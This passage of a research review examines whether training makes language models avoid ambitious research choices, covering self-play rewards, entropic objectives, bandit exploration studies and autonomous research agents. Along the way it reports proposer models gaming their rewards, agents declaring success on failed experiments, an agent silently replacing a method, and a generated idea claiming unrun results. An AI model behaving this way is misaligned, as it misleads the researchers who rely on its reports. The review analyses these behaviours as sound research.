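A common reward for the proposer, according to *CompassPlay* (2026), is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Tasks that the solver always or never solves earn no such reward. If the solver makes eight attempts and each has probability p of success, the proposer's expected reward is

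(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

This reward favours challenging problems over near-certain ones, and is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. But it gives almost nothing for a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, since all eight attempts will almost always fail. Like a pass-or-fail reward, it does not depend on how valuable the solution would be. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) similarly discards problems that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts, and gives the most weight to those it solves once or twice.

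Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 800 problems that a model had proposed at different points in an Absolute Zero training run, and found that later ones were harder to solve. The model's outputs still became more predictable, although less so when it was proposing problems than when it was solving them. So reinforcement learning can make a model's choice of problems more ambitious while making its outputs less varied.

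Proposers also find shortcuts that depend on the reward. *CompassPlay* tested a reward for theorems whose proofs would push the solver's training in the same direction as an example theorem's proof. The proposer could see the example and learned to copy it, until 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies. With the 1 − s reward, the figure fell below 1%. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a reward for medium difficulty can lead a proposer to write badly specified or unsolvable tasks.

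In Pu, Weng and colleagues' *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a proposer wrote Python programs and a solver predicted what they would print. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed. Without a filter that rejected programs with inconsistent outputs, the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed numbers. These programs were difficult to predict, but solving them taught the model nothing useful. The solver's accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%, whereas with the filter it rose to about 70%.

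These experiments show what happens when developers reward a model for its choice of problems. Researchers could test whether ordinary RLVR changes that choice as a side effect by training a model only to solve problems, then asking it to propose some. *CompassPlay* includes a run much like this, in which one model wrote and solved coding tasks but was rewarded only for its solutions. The model averaged 55.0% on coding tests, compared with 56.9% when the proposer also earned the 1 − s reward. Maths scores were almost level, at 48.0% and 47.7% respectively. If training on solutions had made the model propose only trivial tasks, it would probably have learned much less. But this was a single run, and test scores don't directly measure how hard the proposed tasks were.

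*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that where no automatic check exists, models that propose tasks tend to favour tidy, familiar ones and neglect rare, demanding ones. Research planning is closer to this situation than to coding practice, because a program can rarely check whether a research question is worth asking.

Finished models can also settle for a goal they already know how to reach. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), models played a game in which they chose a potion to brew and tried to discover its recipe. Most models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, while people gradually explored and learned the recipes. Repeating a known recipe guarantees success but leaves the others undiscovered. The experiment didn't include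 base models, so it can't show whether RLVR caused this behaviour.

A preference for less work could also look like caution. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose tasks that they then had to do, and they picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious than when it was creative. A model with that preference might avoid a long research project even if the project were certain to succeed.

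Familiarity is another possible explanation. When the agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) was free to set its own tasks, it chose ones that are common in training data and solved them very well. According to the paper, it chose them because the underlying model had probably never learned to generate tasks. The agent's choices changed with the wording of the prompt, and when a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choices on the next run.

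## Training rewards that favour the best result or long-term impact

When Si and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that worked, the average score rose but the best idea in each round got no better. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained models to find one outstanding result, and others have trained them to propose ideas that later researchers are likely to cite. Most of these models found better solutions, or proposed ideas that judges considered more original or important, which suggests that whether post-training makes models conservative depends on what it rewards. Some of these rewards can still discourage risky ideas.

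### From the average to the maximum

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises E[R], the average reward over a model's attempts. The entropic objective replaces it with

log E[exp(βR)],

where β sets how much extra weight high rewards get. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty.) Dividing the result by β puts it back on the same scale as the rewards. It is then close to the average reward when β is near 0, and it approaches the highest possible reward as β grows. If β is negative, the formula becomes the certainty equivalent of a risk-averse CARA agent with α = −β. A positive β therefore does the reverse of risk aversion and makes gambles more attractive.

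Suppose a safe idea scores 0.5 with probability 0.95, an ambitious one scores 0.7 with probability 0.3, and each scores 0 otherwise. The table shows the value each idea would have in training, divided by β.

| | Safe idea | Ambitious idea |
|---|---|---|
| Average (β near 0) | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| β = 1 | 0.480 | 0.266 |
| β = 5 | 0.491 | 0.473 |
| β = 6 | 0.492 | 0.505 |
| β = 20 | 0.497 | 0.640 |
| Maximum (β → ∞) | 0.500 | 0.700 |

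Ordinary training favours the safe idea, but the entropic objective starts to favour the ambitious one at a β of about 5.5. The ambitious idea also scores higher when each idea gets four independent attempts and only the best result counts, averaging 0.53 against the safe idea's 0.50.

With a pass-or-fail reward, raising β doesn't change which project training prefers. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the probability of success is p, then E[exp(βR)] is 1 + p(exp(β) − 1), which rises with p for any positive β. Training would still prefer project A, which has a 95% chance of success, to project B. The entropic objective can favour a long shot only if the reward reflects how good the success would be.

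### Escaping a good-enough answer

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, built this objective into GRPO. Their version changes only the advantage, which becomes

(1/β) × (exp(βR) / group mean of exp(βR) − 1).

The first test was a toy problem with 100 options, each with a fixed reward. The best option had a reward of 1.0, but the program started out strongly favouring one with a reward of 0.6. It stayed with that option when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was 4 or higher. Since no option involved risk, the larger β helped by overcoming this initial preference rather than by changing the program's attitude to risk. A planner that rarely comes up with project B has a similar problem.

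The paper proves that ordinary training can make a model less likely to pick the best option. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of picking the best option, a 70% chance of picking one worth 0.6, and a 29% chance of picking a worthless one. After one ordinary training step of size 1, the chance of picking the best option falls to about 0.95%, because training strengthens the common, fairly good option much more. With β = 8, it rises to about 1.04% instead. The paper also proves that raising β beyond some point makes the improvement smaller.

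On maths problems with pass-or-fail rewards, β affects which problems the model learns from most. According to the formula, ordinary training gets its strongest signal from problems the model solves half the time. At β = 2 the strongest signal comes from problems it solves 27% of the time, and at β = 8 from those it solves about 2% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues trained five models this way. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was about 4 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary GRPO, and first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. In one model, 8% of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, while 3% went the other way. However, two of the five models did no better than their starting versions when both had hundreds of attempts, so the new objective did not always eliminate the loss of rare solutions.

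### Training a model to set one record

A research group may need only one excellent solution, however bad its other attempts are. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single open problem to find one such solution. They point out that ordinary rewards increase very little for a breakthrough. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, getting it down to 1,900 might require a new idea, but a reward based on speed would rise by only about 5%.

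Their method, TTT-Discover, uses the entropic objective and starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. It ranks those solutions mainly by the best result each has led to, whereas earlier methods used the average. It also adjusts β during training, because a large β makes early training unstable and a small one gives almost no signal once improvements become tiny. The researchers ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts per problem with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a cost of about $500.

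The table compares some of the results with the records at the time and with 25,600 attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

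TTT-Discover also set a record for removing noise from single-cell data, but it only matched the best known circle packings and did not beat the top human entry in a second GPU competition. On the Erdős problem, even the untrained model beat the previous record, so training accounts for only part of the improvement over humans. Training made a far larger difference to the GPU program. Comparisons with the untrained model don't isolate the effect of the entropic objective, because that model also couldn't build on earlier solutions.

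### How a large β can cut off a good direction

A model trained to maximise its best result can still become repetitive. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover with a smaller model on four maths problems and sorted its correct solutions into families of algorithms. By the last round, one family made up 82% to 93% of the solutions to each problem.

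One proposed explanation is that standard reinforcement learning penalises variance, but TTT-Discover had already replaced the average-reward objective with one that favours risky attempts. A simpler explanation is that training kept reinforcing whichever family was ahead.

Their remedy trains five small sets of additional weights on top of the same model. An attempt earns a bonus when the five versions predict different things about what should come next, since this suggests that the model hasn't yet learned much about that approach. Another term in the training objective stops the five versions from becoming identical. This method spread the final solutions over the equivalent of 2.2 to 3.3 equally common families, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for TTT-Discover. The best score improved on three problems and fell very slightly on the fourth. The gains were small, and the researchers ran each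 problem only once, so some of the gains could be luck.

On one problem, 18 of the more varied model's 30 best solutions used a technique that appeared in only one of TTT-Discover's top 30. That fits the researchers' view that the model needs to keep trying less common approaches. But on the Erdős problem, the more varied model did not score better.

*CURIO* (2026), by Feng, Yu and colleagues, warns more specifically that a large β can cut off directions that score low at first but would improve with more work. An attempt that scores 0.2 below another gets about 37% as much weight in the objective at β = 5, and less than 2% at β = 20. The entropic objective therefore helps an ambitious idea that occasionally scores very well straight away, but hurts one whose first version is reliably mediocre, even if a later version would be the best of all. Many new research methods start out worse than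 established ones that people have spent years refining.

Feng and colleagues add a curiosity bonus. A small network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each token. The language model receives the bonus when it produces an unusual token that leads to a state the network predicted badly, and the bonus shrinks during training. They compared this method with TTT-Discover on six maths problems, with three model sizes and results averaged over three runs. At every size, the method did better on five problems and tied on the sixth. The largest relative gain was 18.3%, on a matrix problem where the score rose from 0.7846 to 0.9284. Most of the other gains were tiny.

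The highest curiosity bonus tested did worse than no bonus on some problems. The programs also became more varied, but the measure of variety compared their length, number of lines and characters, so two versions of the same idea could count as different.

### Rewarding predicted impact

These methods need a program that can score each attempt within minutes, but the importance of a research idea may take years to become clear. Tong, Li and colleagues (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, 2026) used citations as a proxy for importance. They trained a judge model on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. A version with 4 billion parameters was right on 77.3% of test pairs.

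That judge then supplied the reward for training an idea generator. For each highly cited paper, the generator wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three leading language models then voted on whether the trained generator's idea had more potential impact than one from the same model before this training. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter one 76.5%. Against ideas from the three leading models, the larger generator's average win rate rose from 30.3% before this training to 54.2% after it.

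Much of that improvement depended little on citation data. When trained with a judge that had not learned from citation data, the larger generator still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time. Most of its advantage may therefore have come from learning what language models rate highly. Citation training added another 8.5 percentage points.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted computer science papers into five levels by citations per year and trained a reward model to predict the level from a research goal and an idea. The reward model predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They then used it to train an idea generator and had three language models judge whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the idea in a real paper with the same goal.

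| Judge | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three judges preferred the generator trained with reinforcement learning, but they disagreed greatly about how often its ideas were impactful. The judges may also have been rewarding detail, since Kale and colleagues note that the trained generator wrote more concrete ideas, with named components and clearer steps. One of their examples, a proposal for detecting fake faces, includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run the experiment.

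A judge that sees only the text can't tell whether an idea works. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared untested rewrites of 26 ideas with the originals, which researchers had carried out. In ten pairs, a judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite. *TIGER* (2026) partly addresses this problem by rewriting every idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score, but the judge still has to predict what an experiment would show.

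Citations depend on fashion and visibility, and some important papers attract few at first. Published papers also tend to describe projects that worked, so a judge trained on their citations can learn how much attention an idea would get if it succeeded, but little about how often such ideas fail. It might therefore prefer project B even if B's chance of success were one in a million. This would make a planner reckless, which is the opposite of the problem with success counting.

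Kale and colleagues' five levels favour modest ideas instead. The top level starts at 40 citations a year, so a paper with 4,000 a year earns no more reward than one with 40. The reward also depends on a single predicted level. If an idea is likely to fail but has a small chance of enormous influence, the reward model would probably predict a low level, giving the idea almost no credit for that chance. So a reward for impact can favour either modest or reckless ideas, depending on how developers turn citations into a score.

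### Trading feasibility for novelty

Some idea generators let the user decide how much novelty matters. In *LDC*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and gave the generator an adjustable control for each. As they turned up the novelty control, GPT-4 rated the ideas more novel and less feasible.

| Weight on novelty | Novelty score | Feasibility score |
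|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Human experts also noticed the trade-off between novelty and feasibility, but the two can improve together. When the system adjusted all three controls from sentence to sentence, experts' ratings of the Llama 3 generator's ideas rose from 5.2 to 5.7 for novelty and from 5.7 to 6.4 for feasibility. The system could favour originality in the method and practicality in the experiment plan. The trade-off seems to matter mainly when a developer pushes hard on one quality alone.

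An experiment can be cheap and easy to run but very unlikely to confirm its hypothesis. Penalising low feasibility therefore needn't rule out such long shots, provided the judge doesn't rate a plan as infeasible because its hypothesis is doubtful.

### Post-training that makes proposals more original

Most of these experiments started with models that had already been post-trained. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) started with two Qwen3 base models, so it is a better test of whether post-training itself makes proposals more conventional. It used GRPO to train the models to write long-term research proposals from the titles of grants funded by the US National Science Foundation. The reward gave equal weight to distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance.

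Compared with the base model, the trained agent covered a 27.8% wider range of research directions. Its originality score rose by as much as 66.2 percentage points and its predicted impact by as much as 32.0. Sampling more randomly did not have the same effect. The agent could also choose how adventurous to make each step, for instance by searching distant fields or challenging a basic assumption of its own field. The reward may not have produced the same gains without those options.

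This happened even though part of the reward favoured caution. The reward averaged novelty over all the ideas in a proposal but took feasibility from the weakest experimental plan. Suppose a proposal has four ideas, each with its own plan, and one idea becomes bolder. Its novelty rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its feasibility falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the other plans stay at 0.9, average novelty rises by 0.1, feasibility falls by 0.4, and the total reward drops by 0.1. A developer who wanted proposals with one risky part could average feasibility too, and making one idea bolder in this way would leave the reward unchanged.

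These results contradict the claim that post-training in itself makes models propose conventional research. GRPO narrowed the ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment and broadened them in Kargupta's, but the two experiments used different rewards, starting models and working rules. The rewards developers normally use could still favour safe research, because evidence that a different reward can produce original proposals doesn't show what the usual ones do.

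None of these studies tested a model before and after training on a choice like the one between projects A and B, with the true odds and payoffs given. Kargupta's agent might therefore still pick project A.

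## Whether trained models explore enough before settling on an approach

A research agent that starts with a bold project can still end up with a safe one if it drops the bold idea after one disappointing result. Researchers mostly study such early commitment with simple games in which a player has to find out which option gives the highest reward. In records of longer research projects, agents also give up ambitious ideas early, though this seems to happen more because they misread weak evidence than because they avoid risk.

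### The bandit problem

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Each choice earns a reward and reveals a little about that option only. The player has to balance exploring (testing options it knows little about) against exploiting (taking the one that looks best). A researcher deciding which method to work on next has a similar problem.

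Regret measures the cost of choosing badly. If the best option pays μ* on average and the player picks option aₜ in round t, its regret is

Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).

A greedy player always picks the option with the best average so far, so it can settle permanently on a worse one. Suppose one method works 60% of the time and another 50%, and the player tries each once. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better method fails and the worse one succeeds. The better method then has an average of 0, and the greedy player never returns to it because the other method's one success keeps its average above 0. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* that greedy choice can make expected regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

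The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) avoids this by giving uncertain options a bonus. It picks the option with the highest

Q(a) + C √(log t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the option's average reward so far, N(a) is how often the player has tried it, t is the number of rounds and C sets the size of the bonus. With C = 0.5, an option that has averaged 0.6 over 40 tries scores 0.75, while one that has averaged 0.4 over two tries scores 1.08, so UCB tests the newer option. If that option still averages 0.4 after ten tries, its score drops to 0.71 and UCB returns to the older one. But log t keeps growing, so UCB will eventually check the newer option again.

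A greedy player will take a very risky option if that option has the highest average payoff, so the player isn't risk-averse. Its mistake is to ignore what it could learn from another test.

### What training on bandits changed

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models bandit problems with ten options and 50 rounds. The 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the options on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. The models rarely tried a new option after the first ten rounds.

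The smallest model also tended to copy whichever option appeared most often in its history, even if that option had low rewards. In histories with many repeats, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from learning to predict text, which would mean it originates in the base model.

The largest model often worked out the right option but didn't choose it. The researchers asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and follow them. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. When they did, it still chose the best option it had already tried 58% of the time, and the one UCB recommended 21% of the time.

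Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards increased exploration. The smallest model at first tried fewer options, but after 30,000 updates it tried 12% more than before training. An extra reward for each untried option raised the share of options it tried from 50% to 70%. The largest model performed almost as well as UCB without any training when the researchers made it try every option once at the start, so it could evidently use results well once it had them.

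Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bandits with five options, then tested it on 64 games of 300 rounds each. In the table, a player has abandoned the best option if it never chose that option in the second half of the game.

| Player | Average reward | Rounds spent on best option | Games in which it abandoned the best option |
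|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| After reinforcement learning on the game's rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
| After SFT on UCB's choices | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| After reinforcement learning to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25.0% |

The trained models earned more but sometimes permanently abandoned the best option, which the untrained model never did. The differences are small, since 9.4% is six games out of 64 and UCB abandoned the best option in three. The untrained model's 0% is also weak evidence that it explored well, because it picked the option with the best average in only 65% of rounds and kept going back to the others. A player choosing at random would hardly ever abandon an option either.

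The model trained to match UCB shows how premature abandonment can arise. Its written reasoning nearly always used a slightly different formula:

Q(a) + C √(log(N(a) + 1) / N(a)).

The bonus now depends only on how often the model has tried that option, so it stops growing once the model switches to other options. The model may then never retry an option that starts badly. Chen and colleagues point out that late in a game UCB mostly picks the option with the best average, so a model can get most of the reward for copying UCB by always making the greedy choice.

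The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Schmied and colleagues counted how many options a model tried at least once, while Chen and colleagues checked whether it gave up on the best one. A model can try more options and still give up on each too quickly. The Gemma model also started out trying very few options, whereas Qwen started out switching too much.

Of the bandit studies here, only these two compare the same model before and after training, and in both the training was on bandits, so neither can show what ordinary post-training does to exploration. Chen and colleagues call their starting model "pretrained", but it was Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which had already been post-trained.

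### Early lock-in without bandit training

Trained models often settle on an option very early. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search two planets for gold over 100 rounds. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models nearly always tried Planet X first. At the lowest randomness setting, they chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in 90% to 97% of games. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time.

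Sticking with one planet didn't reduce the gold they found, because the planets were equally good. When one planet gave gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models found gold about 73 or 74 times at the same setting, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. But the better planet was X, which they tended to try first, so a game in which Y was better would have been a harder test. The models also had to answer with a single letter, with no room to reason.

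Choi and colleagues tested a choice closer to research management. A model had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the model could learn this only from their results. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually committed to one partner within a few rounds, and in many games they chose the worse one.

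Picking the worse partner is partly bad luck, since even a careful player who asked each partner 25 questions would rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time. Committing to one after only a few answers is harder to justify. In another experiment, on difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best partner available, but GPT-5 had hardly tested the others.

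Instructions to explore have had mixed results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models given only a broad goal often commit early to worse options, and suggests they need a direct instruction to explore. Choi and colleagues gave such an instruction to ten agents that each held different documents, but the agents chose partners less well than random selection would have.

Reasoning before each choice seems to help models explore. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, distinguish random exploration (switching unpredictably) from directed exploration (deliberately testing the options one knows least about). Letting OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models think before answering increased their directed exploration. They then explored about as much as people when there were two options with fixed payoffs, but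 people directed their exploration better when there were four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. Post-training teaches models to reason at length, so part of it may improve exploration, but this experiment compared answering with and without thinking, not models at different stages of training.

### Choosing laboratory experiments

Bandit tasks leave out the background knowledge a scientist brings to a problem. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on seven real datasets, including ones on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. The models proposed batches of experiments, received the measured results and proposed more.

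References to exploration appeared in 92% of the models' reasoning traces, but the proposals stayed close to experiments the models had already seen. The proposals covered less of the search space than a simple method that takes the best candidate so far and randomly changes one feature. For models without extra tools, a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with choosing rarer or more novel candidates. A tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty helped somewhat.

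Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to explore, rather than having a tendency to avoid exploring. Their main evidence is that the models explored again when the researchers removed the earlier results from the prompt. This is consistent with a model that relies too heavily on whatever is in its prompt. It doesn't fully rule out risk aversion, because removing the history also removes the known safe candidates.

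Akke and colleagues also tested whether the models revised their beliefs too much or too little. A rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move next. If it expected to become more confident in a catalyst tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. So when high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the earlier revisions were too large. All five models showed this pattern, most strongly after the first batch of results, which means they were overreacting to new data.

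Wang and colleagues' bandit results suggest the opposite. They fitted a learning model to the language models' choices and found that each outcome changed the estimated value of an option only a little. But the fit also set the language models' determinism to the highest value allowed, so the estimated learning speed may depend on that limit.

### Dropping ideas after weak tests

Kirgis and colleagues observed something like overreaction in two six-day research projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 studied whether researchers can control a language model's personality by editing its weights, and how to detect when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate on new data. The original authors found the agents' ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, reasonable and interesting. But they rejected both finished papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

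Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, which a risk-averse planner wouldn't do. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent on the tabular question rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with about 110 hours left, began writing a paper to argue that no such detector could exist. The personality agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it saw some basic positive results from one and ignored the other two.

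How much a failed test should count depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the idea was good. Take project B from the earlier example, which has a 5% chance of a result worth 40. Suppose a quick test detects a working idea only 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that B works is

0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 3.7%.

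B is still worth about 1.5, more than A's 0.95, so the agent should continue with B. If the test detects a working idea 90% of the time, a negative result cuts B's chance of working to 0.6% and its value to 0.22, and the agent should stop. An agent that treats the weak test like the strong one will abandon B even if it isn't risk-averse. A risk-averse agent could correctly estimate a 3.7% chance after the weak test and still abandon B.

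The tabular project looks more like a case of misjudged evidence. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the agent's conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed signals can't show that every signal would fail. But Nguyen also wrote that, in his experience, the signals it tried don't work. The agent probably had good reason to drop those signals, but not to stop looking for others.

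The task may also explain some of its behaviour. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing, so a negative-results paper was an obvious fallback. The personality agent did take one late risk when it got an extra day, spending nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method, which failed.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed its budget very differently. It used up its $3,000 of model credit in just over two days, mostly by trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left when it began to scale up a candidate. It also ran underpowered experiments and ended with a negative finding, so stopping too early can't be the whole problem. The coauthors disagree about the cause. Their suggestions include a lack of creativity, short-sightedness and getting locked into early beliefs.

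### Drifting back to familiar methods

An agent can also abandon an idea without reporting the change. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with very little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the projects, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

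One failed project was supposed to combine a learned simulation of an unpredictable world with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. The first version completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard technique where one network chooses actions and another rates them. The new program ran, but it no longer tested the original idea. In another project, an error in reproducing an existing method led to a series of simplifications.

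Switching to a method that runs looks like playing safe, and sometimes it is sensible. Experts had warned, for example, that the tree-search project would be hard to compute. But risk aversion doesn't explain everything the agents did. In a project on the card game Hanabi, the agent kept going back to a familiar but outdated software library that had repeatedly failed, even after it was told to use another one.

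Trehan and Chopra blame RLHF for one fault, the agents' habit of declaring success when an experiment has clearly failed. They suggest that training models to be agreeable makes them too optimistic, but they didn't test this. Excessive optimism would make an agent stick with a failing idea rather than drop it. Trehan and Chopra attribute the agents' reliance on familiar methods to the training data. They quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found that models are overconfident in existing methods and noted that papers rarely explain why an obvious approach fails. A base model trained on those papers could learn this overconfidence before any post-training.

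Neither set of research projects compares a model before and after post-training, so they can't show whether post-training made the agents give up early. A base model probably couldn't manage a six-day project. A smaller experiment could give every checkpoint after SFT the same project log, ending with either a weak or a strong negative test. Each checkpoint would then estimate the chance that the idea still works and say whether to continue. If later checkpoints gave lower estimates after the weak test, training would have changed how they judge evidence. If they gave the same estimates but quit more often, a growing dislike of risk would be a better explanation.

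## What models choose when they pick research directions

Four recent studies test language models on research decisions instead of lotteries, poems or bandit games. In one, models chose between two next steps for a project. In two others, they proposed research ideas or hypotheses, and in the fourth, they designed experiments for a given problem. None of the studies compares a base model with its post-trained version, so they can't show whether post-training caused the models' choices.

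### Choosing between two next steps

Trehan and Chopra built their test from the future-work suggestions in 19 machine-learning papers that came out after the tested models' stated training cut-offs. Each of the 80 questions pairs one of these suggestions with a step from a similar paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked that each alternative was different but plausible. Eight models answered every question twice, once with the options in each order, to separate real preferences from a habit of picking the first option.

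| Model | Authors' step both times | Other step both times | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
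| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The people in the pilot study saw each pair in only one order and chose the authors' step 61% of the time. If we count each model answer separately to make the figures comparable, the models chose the authors' step 55% to 76% of the time. By that measure, most models chose it about as often as the people did, although the people answered only 23 of the 80 questions.

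The authors may have recommended an easy follow-up, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily timid. Experts often disagree about research proposals too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, and at first their preferences matched only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among judgments they felt strongly confident about.

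The models in Trehan and Chopra's test often disagreed with the authors on the same questions. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose against the authors both times. If each model had done so independently at the average rate, we would expect about 11 such pairs. The models may share a preference, or the step they chose may have been better in those pairs.

To see whether the wording of the prompt caused the disagreements, Trehan and Chopra repeated all 169 with small changes. They removed the sentence that told the model it was a research assistant, removed the research goal, or rephrased the question. Between 67% and 80% of the disagreements persisted, depending on the change. In most of the others, the model's choice came to depend on the order of the options, and only 2% to 7% turned into consistent agreement with the authors. Trehan and Chopra did not repeat the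 questions on which models had agreed with the authors, so we don't know whether those choices were more stable.

In another variation, they asked the models to predict which step the authors would choose. GPT-5.2 Pro had disagreed with the authors in 24 cases, and in 5 of these it now picked the authors' step. In those 5 cases, it could apparently tell what the authors would choose but had still recommended something else.

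Because the prompt supplies both options, this test can't detect a model that would never have thought of the bolder one. The prompt also gives no odds or payoffs, so if a model did pick the safer step, the cause could be bad forecasts, risk aversion or counting successes without weighing their value.

### Is scaling up the safer choice?

Trehan and Chopra sorted the options in these disagreements into five types, such as changing a method, building datasets, or applying the work in practice. One type, scaling and generalisation, covers testing an existing method at larger sizes, in new fields or under harder conditions. In 47 of the 169 disagreements, the model chose scaling when the authors had recommended another type of step, and the reverse happened in 9.

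The count behind this apparent drift toward scaling covers only disagreements and doesn't adjust for how often a scaling option was available. If the alternatives in the test were often scaling steps, even a model with no preference would seem to drift that way.

The study also didn't measure whether scaling is the safer choice. Scaling is safe in that testing an existing method on ten new datasets will almost certainly produce something to report. But the method might fail on most of them, and large-scale tests can be expensive. Whether scaling is conservative also depends on the alternative. In 23 of the 47 cases, scaling replaced the authors' change of method, and inventing a new method is usually riskier than testing an old one more widely. In another 12, it replaced the authors' application of the work, which may have been safer than scaling.

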